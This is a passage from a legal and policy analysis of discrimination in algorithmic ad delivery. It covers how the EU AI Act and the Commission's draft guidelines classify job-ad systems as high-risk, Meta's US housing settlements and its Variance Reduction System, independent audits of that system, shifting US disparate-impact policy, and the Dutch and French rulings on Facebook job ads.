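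Labelling duties under Article 50 also depend on more than output type. An AI-written newspaper article on a council decision needs a visible label unless a person has properly reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, while AI-written advertising copy usually needs none. Whether a picture is a deep fake depends partly on who is likely to see it, since children or people unfamiliar with AI may believe it when other viewers would not. An advertiser must judge this before its ad runs, although the platform will choose much of the audience.

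## The EU AI Act: oversight by intended function

Article 50 is unusual within the AI Act because it starts from the form of an output. The Act's heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are classified by their purpose. These systems are legal, but the companies that make and use them must look for and reduce risks such as discrimination, and keep records.

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device. Others are high-risk because their purpose appears in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including by placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates.

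These tasks produce different outputs. An ad system selects who sees the ad, filtering software ranks or shortlists CVs, and an evaluation tool might give each candidate a score. Point 4(a) groups them because they all affect who gets work. In the warehouse example, the software that selected who saw the job ad would fall into the same category as the software that later sorted the CVs.

Classification depends on the purpose the provider states. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this test. The provider must classify its system before releasing it. A system stays on the high-risk list even if a recruiter approves every output, because that approval does not change the system's purpose.

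### Job ads in the draft guidelines

The European Commission published the draft for public comment on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no final version, so the Commission may still change its reading, and even a final version would not be binding.

In the draft, the European Commission treats recruitment as starting before anyone applies. An algorithm that tailors an ad's placement to certain people determines "who becomes aware of" a vacancy. One example, which closely resembles Instagram, is a social media system that collects data on users' browsing and characteristics. It uses this data and criteria supplied by advertisers, such as age, education or sector, to identify and prioritize an audience. The Commission considers this system high-risk because it can affect which candidates learn about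 a job.

The word "prioritizes" covers the platform's own choices. A rule that covered only the advertiser's criteria would have missed the skew in Ali and colleagues' job ads.

Under the draft's reading of point 4(a), a job ad has to concern a concrete vacancy. A campaign that presents a company as a good place to work therefore falls outside the point, even if software optimizes its audience by engagement or general demographics.

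The draft also leaves out contextual targeting, in which software places an ad based on the content of a web page rather than who is reading it. If the warehouse ad appeared on a website for forklift drivers, every visitor could see it, and the Commission reasons that nobody is excluded. The audience might still be 90% male if the website's visitors were.

Another exclusion covers ads whose audience follows directly from an objective requirement of the job, such as a professional licence, rather than from an employer's preference. A platform could not use this exclusion just because men click on warehouse ads more often, since a higher click rate is not a job requirement.

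Applied to the ads that researchers have tested, the draft gives roughly these results:

| Ad | Who tested it | Covered by point 4(a)? |
|---|---|---|
| Lumber, supermarket and taxi jobs | Ali and colleagues | Yes, because the ads led to real vacancies |
| Delivery jobs at Domino's and Instacart | Imana and colleagues | Yes, for the same reason |
| "Information about STEM careers" | Lambrecht and Tucker | No, because there was no vacancy |
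| Career guide for project managers | Kaplan and colleagues | No, because there was no vacancy |
| For-profit and public colleges | Imana and colleagues | No, because a college place is not a job |
| Help for entrepreneurs | Corpus and Koenecke | Probably not |

The education part of Annex III does not cover the college ads either. It is limited to systems that determine admission, evaluate learning, assess the right level of education for a person or watch for cheating.

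Requiring a vacancy makes point 4(a) easier to apply but creates an odd boundary. The list would include a delivery system that showed a vacancy for a laboratory technician more often to men, but not one that did the same with general information about scientific careers, as Facebook did with the STEM ad. That information might still influence whether someone ever trains as a technician.

### One system for every kind of ad

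Meta's system delivers ads for shoes, holidays and jobs. None of the draft's examples under point 4(a) deals with such a general system, and Meta could argue that the system's purpose is simply to place ads.

The European Commission's general rule for systems with several purposes makes this argument difficult. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude the uses in Annex III, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding such a use in the terms of service does not exclude it if the provider's marketing promotes it. Meta accepts job ads and has special targeting rules for them, so it would struggle to claim that it did not foresee them.

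Meta's delivery system is therefore probably high-risk under the draft. But the Act classifies whole systems, so the same software would also be high-risk when it placed ads for running shoes. The documentation and testing requirements would apply to a system that mostly handles ads of little consequence.

Meta could try to avoid this by building a separate system for job ads and barring those ads from the general one. It is unclear how separate the two systems would have to be. The European Commission proposes to treat connected AI systems as one when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, so a job-ad model that relied on the same stored summaries of user behaviour as the shoe-ad model might not be separate enough.

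### Exemptions for minor tasks

A system with a purpose on the list can still escape the high-risk category. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system that does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
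- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

According to the European Commission, software that schedules job interviews performs a narrow procedural task. So does software that checks an applicant's bar membership number against an official register and reports only whether it matches. Finding the laws relevant to a benefits claim might be a preparatory task, as long as the software does not evaluate the claim. Software that ranks applicants or labels their documents "useful" and "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task.

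The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It has to write down its reasons before releasing the system and enter the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the reasons, overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

The Act generally sorts AI systems by function, but its exemptions also depend on where a system sits in the decision process. Interview-scheduling software and CV-ranking software are both used in recruitment, but only the ranking influences who gets the job. Under the Commission's draft, the decisive factor for preparatory tasks is the task's role in the process and its "proximity to the final human decision".

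If regulators looked only at a component's position, a company could divide one influential system into several parts that each seemed minor. The Commission's proposal to treat connected systems as one addresses this. A component that would qualify for an exemption on its own loses it if the combined system materially influences a decision.

### Why profiling rules out an exemption

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however minor its task. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests, reliability or behaviour. Predicting what people will do is profiling, though sorting them by age or height may not be.

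The estimated action rate in an ad auction is a prediction of how someone will behave, based on personal data, so a system that relies on it to place job ads is profiling people and cannot use the exemptions. Meta therefore cannot claim an exemption by arguing that ad delivery is only preparatory because it happens long before an employer chooses anyone.

Profiling alone, however, does not put a system on the Annex III list. A model that predicts who will buy shoes profiles people as thoroughly as one that predicts who will click on a job ad, but selling shoes is not a listed purpose.

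Under the European Commission's interpretation, a system that places job ads without profiling would also be high-risk if it meaningfully conditions access to jobs or could lead to discrimination. The Commission therefore considers a system's possible effects on people even when it interprets a list of functions.

### Four systems under the Act

The table shows how the Act, read with the draft, would probably treat a tool that writes job ads and a delivery algorithm used for three kinds of ad.

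| System | Purpose in Annex III? | Exemption? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that writes job ads | Sometimes | Yes, if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications | Usually not high-risk |
| Delivery algorithm for job ads | Yes, point 4(a) | No, because it profiles people | High-risk |
| Delivery algorithm for housing ads | No | Not needed | Not high-risk, unless the system also carries job ads |
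| Delivery algorithm for public-service ads | No, unless the ad is for a job | Not needed | Not high-risk, unless the system also carries job ads |

The European Commission's example for the writing tool is software that generates job descriptions. If a recruiter has already listed the tasks and necessary qualifications, the software performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. If it works out the qualifications itself from a brief description of the job, the exemption does not apply. An unnecessary requirement, such as five years' experience for a junior post, could put off people who would have done the job well.

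Both versions of the tool produce the same type of output, a page of text. They differ in whether a person or the software chose the requirements.

The draft's example does not cover pictures, and a generated photograph may not be as minor as the wording. In Kaplan and colleagues' job ads, the face pictured affected who saw the ad. If the recruiter makes the picture with an unconnected program, it is probably outside the list or exempt. If Meta's own assistant makes the picture and Meta's auction uses it to predict who will click, the Commission could treat the two as one high-risk system.

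The main uncertainty for the delivery algorithm used for job ads is whether the Commission will keep its rule for multi-purpose systems in the final guidelines. Without that rule, Meta could more plausibly argue that it never intended its system for recruitment.

Annex III covers job ads but not housing ads. Its section on essential services covers eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness, the pricing of life and health insurance, and emergency calls, none of which includes showing someone a flat to rent. The list is exhaustive, so a regulator cannot extend it to housing ads just because they seem similar to job ads.

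But if Meta uses one system for both job and housing ads, that system is high-risk because it places job ads. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the risks of using it for its intended purpose, which would include placing housing ads. Meta might then have to examine racial skew in housing ads, which it would not have to do if it used a separate system for them. Whether the Act protects someone looking for a home could therefore depend on how a company divides its software.

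The result for public-service ads is similar. Suppose a city pays Instagram to tell parents about a childcare benefit, and few fathers see the ad. Annex III covers systems used by public authorities, or on their behalf, to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. Instagram would be deciding which parents hear about the benefit without evaluating whether they are eligible for it.

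This is hard to reconcile with how the Commission treats job ads, where it regards finding out about an opportunity as part of having access to it. A parent who has never heard of a benefit is unlikely to claim it, just as a worker is unlikely to apply for a vacancy they haven't seen.

Corpus and Koenecke's campaign for entrepreneurs is a less certain case. The employment area of Annex III includes "access to self-employment", which the Commission interprets broadly enough to cover systems that control freelancers' access to work. But point 4(a) concerns recruitment and selection, and a website about taxes and grants doesn't recruit or select anyone. An ad for a vacancy at the agency would be an ordinary job ad.

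### The delay to December 2027

None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

The EU said the delay was mainly because technical standards and the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules were late. In *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so the missing standards leave companies with more legal risk.

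Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Meta revises its ad models often, so this exemption may not protect it for long. It is debatable whether retraining a model on new clicks counts as a change in design.

### Duties of providers and deployers

From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce the system's risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after release. For job ads, the provider checks its own compliance. Within Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor.

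Meta would be the provider of its delivery system. Its American headquarters would not exempt it, because the Act covers any provider that puts an AI system into service in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission, through its AI Office, supervises AI embedded in very large platforms and would begin with the risk assessments those platforms already carry out under the Digital Services Act.

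The Act has always let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as people's race, to find and correct bias, if no other data would work and if they protect the data and delete them afterwards. The 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, but did not require them to use it. Meta could therefore test a separate housing-ad system for racial skew, but would not have to.

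Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, watch for problems and keep the records it generates. Meta runs its own delivery system, so it would probably be both provider and deployer.

The warehouse might be a deployer too, if the Commission's broad reading of that term in its Article 50 guidelines also applies here. It would then have to watch for problems in an auction whose bids and predictions it cannot see.

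Article 27 of the Act requires only some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They are public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. A public hospital that advertised for nurses on Instagram would have to make the assessment if it counted as a deployer, but a private warehouse advertising jobs there would not. Meta does not seem to belong to any of these groups when it delivers job ads, although it holds the delivery data that the hospital would need for its assessment.

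The assessment must cover which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm it might do them, and what the organization will do if that happens. The organization must send the results to the authority that supervises AI systems. A questionnaire for the assessment is still in draft, and the European Commission is accepting comments on it until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

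A related method for EU-funded AI researchers shows what such an assessment might involve. As Rijo (2026) describes in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, it rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale. It does not average the ratings across rights, so a low risk to privacy cannot offset a high risk of discrimination.

### The case for and against a list of functions

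A company can compare its product with the list of functions in Annex III during development, before the product has affected anyone, whereas nobody can measure skew until ads have run. The comparison requires no data about anyone's sex or race, and the classification is the same in every EU country. Because the list classifies systems by function, Meta would gain nothing by describing its delivery system as a ranking, a prediction or a decision.

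The classification depends on a description that the provider writes, though, and the provider has a reason to write it narrowly. The Commission's rule about inconsistent marketing and the power of authorities to overrule a classification limit this, but both work only if an authority notices the problem and has the staff to investigate.

A list also puts systems with the same purpose in the same category, whether or not their results are biased. Point 4(a) covers both Facebook and LinkedIn, although the 2021 audit of job ads found a clear skew only on Facebook. This is a reasonable way to decide who must check for bias, since LinkedIn's next model might perform worse. But the Act sets no maximum gap between men's and women's exposure to a job ad, so classification alone does not guarantee either sex a fair share.

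The most serious weakness of Annex III is that it leaves out systems used only for housing and public-service ads. Neither Annex III nor Article 50 requires anyone to examine who sees these ads, so sorting by function does no better here than sorting by output type.

The European Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses to it without a full new law. A new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as those already listed. Housing could plausibly count as an essential private service, and in the 2019 experiments, different housing ads reached audiences with different racial makeups. But those experiments took place in North Carolina, and the Commission would want evidence from Europe. The AI Act may not require any platform to collect that evidence as long as housing ads stay off the list.

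## The Meta housing settlement: oversight by measured effect

The EU's list of high-risk uses leaves out housing ads, but in June 2022 Meta and the US Department of Justice signed an agreement over these ads that judged Meta's delivery system by its results. Its main requirement was that Meta compare the people who saw a housing ad with the people who could have seen it, and keep the difference small for most ads. This requirement did not depend on the system's type of output or the purpose Meta stated for it.

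An earlier settlement had taken another approach, restricting the information that advertisers and algorithms could use.

### The 2019 settlement and the housing charge

In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organization, and other groups sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from housing ads. The parties settled a year later. By December 2019, Facebook had removed targeting options that described or closely related to protected traits from its tools for placing housing ads. It had also begun to publish current housing ads in a searchable library, where people could find ads the system had not shown them. But these changes did not alter how Facebook delivered ads.

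The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) objected to ad delivery as well as targeting. On March 28, 2019, it charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act, the main federal law against housing discrimination. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the charge, which brought in the Justice Department. The Justice Department and Facebook then extended the deadline for a lawsuit while they negotiated, according to the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022).

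### Audiences built without protected traits

The 2019 settlement also changed Facebook's lookalike tool, which finds people who resemble those on an advertiser's list. For housing, job and credit ads, the tool could no longer consider several fields in users' profiles, including age, gender, religious views, political views, school and ZIP code. It could still use people's online behaviour. Facebook called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

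*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, an audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues, tested whether the new tool produced more balanced audiences than the old one. The researchers made lists of 10,000 New York voters with a known share of men, had each tool build an audience from every list, and showed both audiences the same ad for Google's search engine.

| Advertiser's list | Audience reached with the old tool | Audience reached with the new tool |
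|---|---|---|
| Women only | 96.1% women | 91.2% women |
| Men only | Over 99% men | Over 95% men |

Results for age were similar. When the list contained only people aged 18 to 24, the average age of the people reached was about 22 with either tool.

Facebook does not report race, so the researchers used its audience-size estimates to work out how much each new audience overlapped with two large lists of North Carolina voters, one Black and one white. A Special Ad Audience built from 10,000 Black voters included about 62% of the people on the Black list whom Facebook could reach, and 12% of those on the white list. One built from white voters included 10% of those on the Black list and 36% of those on the white list. Most members of these audiences were on neither list, so Sapiezynski and colleagues call the racial results suggestive rather than conclusive.

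The team also tried the tool as an employer might, to find people similar to its current staff. Using Facebook as the employer, the team generated over 12 million possible company email addresses, about 11,000 of which matched real users. Men made up 88% of the people reached by a job ad aimed at the resulting Special Ad Audience, compared with 54% for an audience built from random Americans. Nearly half of the people reached through the Special Ad Audience were men aged 25 to 34.

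The tool did not need data on anyone's sex to do this, because many other facts about a person correlate with sex, and a model with enough of them can reproduce the pattern. Sapiezynski and colleagues did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The company seems to have removed the inputs it promised to remove, with little effect on who saw the ads.

### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022, and filed the settlement the same day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint challenged three practices: letting advertisers target housing ads by protected traits, building lookalike audiences with an algorithm that could consider those traits, and using such traits to decide which members of an audience saw an ad.

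The department alleged that Meta had intentionally discriminated (disparate treatment) by designing algorithms that relied on protected traits. It also alleged that the algorithms affected groups differently (disparate impact). Meta denied any wrongdoing, and no court ruled on either claim.

Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, but for a company of its size, the changes to its advertising system mattered far more. Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022 and build a new system to even out delivery by sex and estimated race.

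The settlement did not at first specify how even delivery had to be. Meta and the Justice Department had until December 2022 to agree on targets. If they did, the settlement would last four years; otherwise it would lapse and the department could take Meta to trial. They reached a final agreement in January 2023, after a short extension. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court that the term would end on June 27, 2026.

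### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta calls the new system the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta launched it for housing ads in January 2023 and voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads. Advertisers must declare when an ad belongs to one of these categories, and the declaration switches the system on.

Meta first needs a comparison audience. The settlement defines the eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Heavy users count for more than light users, because the system weights people by the number of ads they saw in that time. For each group, this gives an eligible ratio:

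eligible ratio = ads seen by eligible people in the group ÷ ads seen by all eligible people

Suppose 100 women and 100 men meet the targeting criteria for a landlord's ad. If each woman saw 300 ads last month and each man saw 200, the eligible ratio is 60% women and 40% men, even though the audience is evenly split.

The weighting reflects how many chances Meta has to show each group an ad, but it also means that past delivery helps set the standard for future delivery. Ebadolahi (2025) argues that a goal for fair delivery should be independent of past results in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide to the system written for Upturn, the advocacy group that took part in the 2019 experiments.

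The baseline also depends on the advertiser's targeting. If an employer uploads a list that is 88% men, VRS is designed to deliver the ad to an audience that is about 88% men. It corrects only the skew that arises after targeting, so the limits on targeting are still necessary.

Once the ad is running, Meta calculates each group's delivery ratio, which is the group's share of the ad's impressions. Timmaraju and colleagues measure skew by variance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios.

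If an ad's eligible ratio is 50% for men and 50% for women, and 72% of its impressions go to men and 28% to women, then

variance = ½ × (|0.50 − 0.72| + |0.50 − 0.28|) = 0.22

Matching the eligible audience would require moving 22% of the impressions from men to women. For race, the formula uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Meta takes sex from users' profiles. It estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, and some of those estimates are wrong.

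Meta cannot undo past impressions, so the system has to steer later ones. Suppose an ad has had 1,000 of its eventual 4,000 impressions, 720 of them among men. To reduce the variance to zero, men would have to receive 1,280 of the remaining 3,000, or about 43%. To reduce it to 0.10, they could receive 1,680, or 56%.

The system steers by adding a multiplier to the auction rule:

total value = advertiser bid × multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality score

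In the first warehouse example, the job ad was worth 0.12 for women and lost to a running-shoe ad worth 0.15. With a multiplier of 1.4, its value for women becomes

10 × 1.4 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.16

and the job ad wins. Here a multiplier of 1.2 would have changed nothing, because the total of 0.14 would still lose to the running shoes. Meta adjusts the bid on the employer's behalf and does not tell the employer that it has done so.

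The part of the system that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid receives the latest variance measurement and an embedding that summarizes the user, Imana and colleagues explain. It does not receive the user's sex or race. A model trained on past data uses these inputs to predict which adjustment is most likely to reduce the variance. The system therefore depends on the same kind of correlation that made the 2019 remedy ineffective. A summary of someone's behaviour can indicate sex or race well enough to skew an audience or to correct the skew.

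### Targets for most ads, not for every ad

The settlement does not require low variance for each ad. Its targets concern coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below 10% or 5%. They rose in stages during 2023. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta paid and the Justice Department approved as independent reviewer, checked the results. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the final targets and the results in Guidehouse's first report were as follows:

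| Limit on variance | Target by April 2023 | Coverage reported for that period | Target from the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Meta met all four of the first targets. Slightly lower targets applied to the wider group of ads with at least 300 impressions, and ads with fewer impressions had no targets. Guidehouse later verified that Meta had also met the final targets between May and August 2024.

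An ad with a variance of 0.22 does not breach these terms by itself, because up to 8.3% of the larger ads may exceed the 10% limit for sex and up to 19% may exceed it for race. An ad whose eligible audience is half men and half women can also be delivered to an audience that is 60% men without exceeding the limit.

Allowing some exceptions is reasonable, because an ad with a few hundred impressions can have an uneven audience by chance, and in Imana and colleagues' tests the system began to have an effect only after a few hours. But someone looking for a flat cannot tell from the coverage figures whether the ads that matter to her are among the exceptions.

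### The 2025 evaluation

Guidehouse worked from figures that Meta supplied and did not run ads of its own. Imana and colleagues conducted the first independent test of the system by running the same ad twice, once with VRS and once without.

The researchers could not run undeclared copies of real housing ads, because Meta may reject a housing ad that the advertiser has not declared. They instead used six ads for other things (a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services) and declared one copy of each as a housing ad. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The two copies went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other, and each audience list contained equal numbers of Black and white voters and of men and women. Six ads, three repetitions, and separate tests for race and sex made 36 paired experiments.

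VRS reduced racial skew considerably. Racial variance, which was above 10% in every test without VRS, fell below 10% in all 18 race tests and below 5% in 15 of them. The tests showed less about skew by sex, which was already small without VRS.

One step in this calculation looks circular. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads VRS had corrected. Those ads would look good against their own average if VRS had only made them similar to one another, even at the wrong level. However, the estimate (42% Black and 58% white) is very close to the make-up of the accounts Meta matched to the uploaded lists (43% Black and 57% white). The researchers worked out the matched-account figures separately, so the main result probably holds.

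Across the 36 experiments, the ads with VRS also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. An advertiser whose $20 would have reached 1,000 people without VRS could expect to reach about 900 with it.

Some extra cost may be unavoidable if one group is more expensive to reach, as women were in the second warehouse example. Meta could absorb some of this cost, but under the present design advertisers pay it, and Meta does not tell them how much it is.

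### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues tested whether the cost had to be this high by comparing VRS with a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a single $20 campaign with VRS alongside them. They repeated this comparison 36 times.

In the great majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person. This is strong evidence that Meta could reach more people for the same money, but weaker evidence about balance, because equal spending does not guarantee equal exposure when prices differ. In the state agency's trial on Google, splitting the budget raised costs, but that trial compared split campaigns with uncorrected ones.

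Landlords could not use this method themselves, because Meta does not let housing advertisers target by race or sex. Meta would have to divide the budget for them, using the same estimates of race that it uses for VRS. It already offers tools that distribute an advertiser's budget automatically. Advertisers would also find a split budget much easier to understand than an undisclosed multiplier set by a machine-learning model.

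### Weaker results for job and credit ads

Meta's voluntary extension to job and credit ads seems to provide much less protection. Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad as a housing, job and credit ad in turn, and ran each version to three audiences.

| How the researchers declared the ad | Share of Black users in the audience |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
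| None of these | 60–65% |

The variance for the job and credit versions, measured against the estimated baseline of 42%, stayed above the 10% limit for housing ads and close to the results without VRS. The settlement's targets do not cover job or credit ads, and Meta has not published its own targets for them.

This comparison used one ad and measured only race, so it does not show how well the system would deliver the warehouse job ad to women. But Meta applied what it described as the same system to all three categories, and the correction was clearly effective only in the one where a court could enforce it.

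### What the targets leave out

The settlement's variance metric counts impressions rather than reach, the number of distinct people who see an ad. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad that Meta shows once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach instead.

Meta can also meet the coverage targets while leaving out its largest ads, because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. The researchers estimated how much this could matter using about 33,000 political ads from Meta's public library, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The final target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 79% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were a random selection.

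Housing ads may vary less in size than political ads, and there is no evidence that Meta has selected ads in this way. Guidehouse could check by comparing the sizes of ads that meet the limit with those that do not. Separate targets for small and large ads would prevent the problem.

Another weakness is that Meta can equalize delivery by showing the ad to fewer people, which researchers call levelling down. Suppose an ad with a 50/50 eligible ratio would appear 720 times to men and 280 times to women. If Meta cuts the men's impressions to 280, the variance falls from 0.22 to zero, but no more women see the ad. In the warehouse example, a multiplier of 0.6 for men would lower the job ad's value to 0.14, so the running shoe ad would win the men's auctions as well.

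Something like this happened in the evaluation. The hair-product ad normally reached a disproportionate number of Black users and women. In four of its six paired experiments, turning on VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups compared. In a fifth, one group lost substantially and the other did not gain enough to make up for it. A rule that total impressions may not fall would address this, at some cost to Meta or its advertisers.

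Levelling down may sometimes help users, however. If a lender advertises expensive loans mainly to Black users, showing them the ad less often may protect them, as it might with ads for a low-quality college. But for an ordinary flat or job, levelling down improves the figures without giving anyone a new opportunity.

The targets also cover only race and sex. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination by religion, disability, national origin and family status too, so an ad that rarely reached disabled people could meet every target. Ebadolahi adds that the system does not address combinations of traits. If an ad appeared 500 times to Black women and 500 times to white men, and the eligible audience was evenly divided by race and sex, the variance would be zero on both measures even though no Black men or white women had seen the ad.

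Most of these problems come from the choice of measurement, which matters more in the settlement than in a law based on function, such as the AI Act. A vague description might let a system avoid scrutiny under the Act altogether. The settlement certainly subjects Meta's system to scrutiny, but it gives the company a reason to optimize for whatever number the reviewer checks.

### After court oversight ended

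The settlement's four-year term was due to end on June 27, 2026. Meta's duty to run VRS and the court's authority to enforce it lasted only for that term. As of early December 2026, no extension or replacement appears to be public.

Meta also does not appear to have said whether it still uses the system. It still has a special category for housing ads. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that records successive versions of web pages, captured Meta's help page on employment, housing and financial ads in September. Meta's instructions for developers generally set the age range for these ads at 18 to 65 and over. But these are limits on targeting, which any advertiser can see. Meta could keep them while weakening or switching off the correction to delivery.

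There was already little public reporting on the system. The settlement required a compliance report every four months. In January 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case listed five reports from the reviewer, the latest from late 2024. Researchers could repeat the paired experiments to find out whether declaring an ad as housing still changes its audience.

The end of the settlement also allowed the Justice Department to bring a new case against Meta over conduct after June 2022. The department had promised not to sue over the same practices while the settlement lasted, but it had permanently given up only the claims it held at that date. By the time the settlement ended, however, the federal government had turned against one of the two legal theories behind the original lawsuit.

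### Federal policy on disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the order, the law "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes", as quoted in Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026).

Several agencies then acted on it. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, a civil rights law that covers organizations receiving federal money (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department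 rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). These changes matter more to schools and transport agencies than to an advertising platform.

HUD's proposal of January 14, 2026, bears directly on housing ads. It would remove the agency's disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leave the question of disparate impact to the courts (HUD, 2026). HUD objected that the regulations presumed discrimination from "any variance in outcomes" between groups. That description omits an important part of the test. A defendant could justify a disparity by showing that the practice was necessary for a legitimate purpose, and the plaintiff could then still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. Evidence like the budget-splitting experiments might be useful at that stage.

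In a later proposal, HUD turned to its own Title VI rules.

HUD had tried to narrow the doctrine before. A rule it proposed in August 2019 would have given a company a defence if its model predicted something legitimate and did not rely on close substitutes for protected traits. Sapiezynski and colleagues argued that this would not work, because removing protected traits from Facebook's lookalike tool had barely changed its audiences in their audit. The first Trump administration finalized new regulations but was blocked from putting them into effect, and the Biden administration restored the earlier ones, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC).

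HUD alone cannot abolish disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Act allows them. Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue without HUD's regulations, though they would have less guidance about what they need to prove. Under the policy, the Justice Department can also still bring claims of intentional discrimination, such as its allegation that Meta designed algorithms to use protected traits.

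The larger practical loss may be in investigation. The case that led to the 2022 settlement began with a complaint that HUD filed on its own initiative, before the 2019 experiments gave outsiders good evidence about ad delivery. A home-seeker who never sees an ad is unlikely to start such a case, and a federal government that rejects disparate impact has little reason to look for a skew that nobody intended.

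States may take on some of this enforcement instead. NFHA (2026) reported that in September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment remained enforceable and that they would continue to enforce them. States and cities also have their own discrimination laws. The lawsuit over Meta's college ads, for example, relies on the District of Columbia's human rights and consumer protection laws, so it does not depend on HUD's regulations.

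## The Dutch and French rulings on Facebook job ads

In 2025, while US federal agencies were abandoning disparate impact, two European equality bodies applied its closest European counterpart, indirect discrimination, to Facebook's job ads. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta on 18 February, and France's Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights) did so on 10 October. Both rulings are not legally binding, and they relied on general equality law, which has no special category for AI.

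The evidence in both cases came from Global Witness, an international campaign group that bought job ads on Facebook and recorded who saw them.

### Real vacancies on Facebook

Global Witness became interested in Facebook job ads in April 2019, when Facebook's public ad library showed that only 3% of the people who had seen an ad for jobs at Facebook itself were 55 or older, compared with nearly 20% of the platform's UK users. Global Witness could not tell from the library whether Facebook's recruiters or its delivery system had caused the gap. To rule out the recruiters as the cause, the group then placed its own job ads in the UK.

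The group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them with gender-neutral words and pictures, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organization Bureau Clara Wichmann. The group did not choose an audience by sex but left that to Facebook's "optimisation for ad delivery".

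Global Witness later ran similar ads in France, the Netherlands, Ireland, India and South Africa. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*, the French and Dutch ads ran over two-day periods between February and April 2023. Ekklesia, a British news and comment site, gives the pooled results for all six countries and some of the Dutch results.

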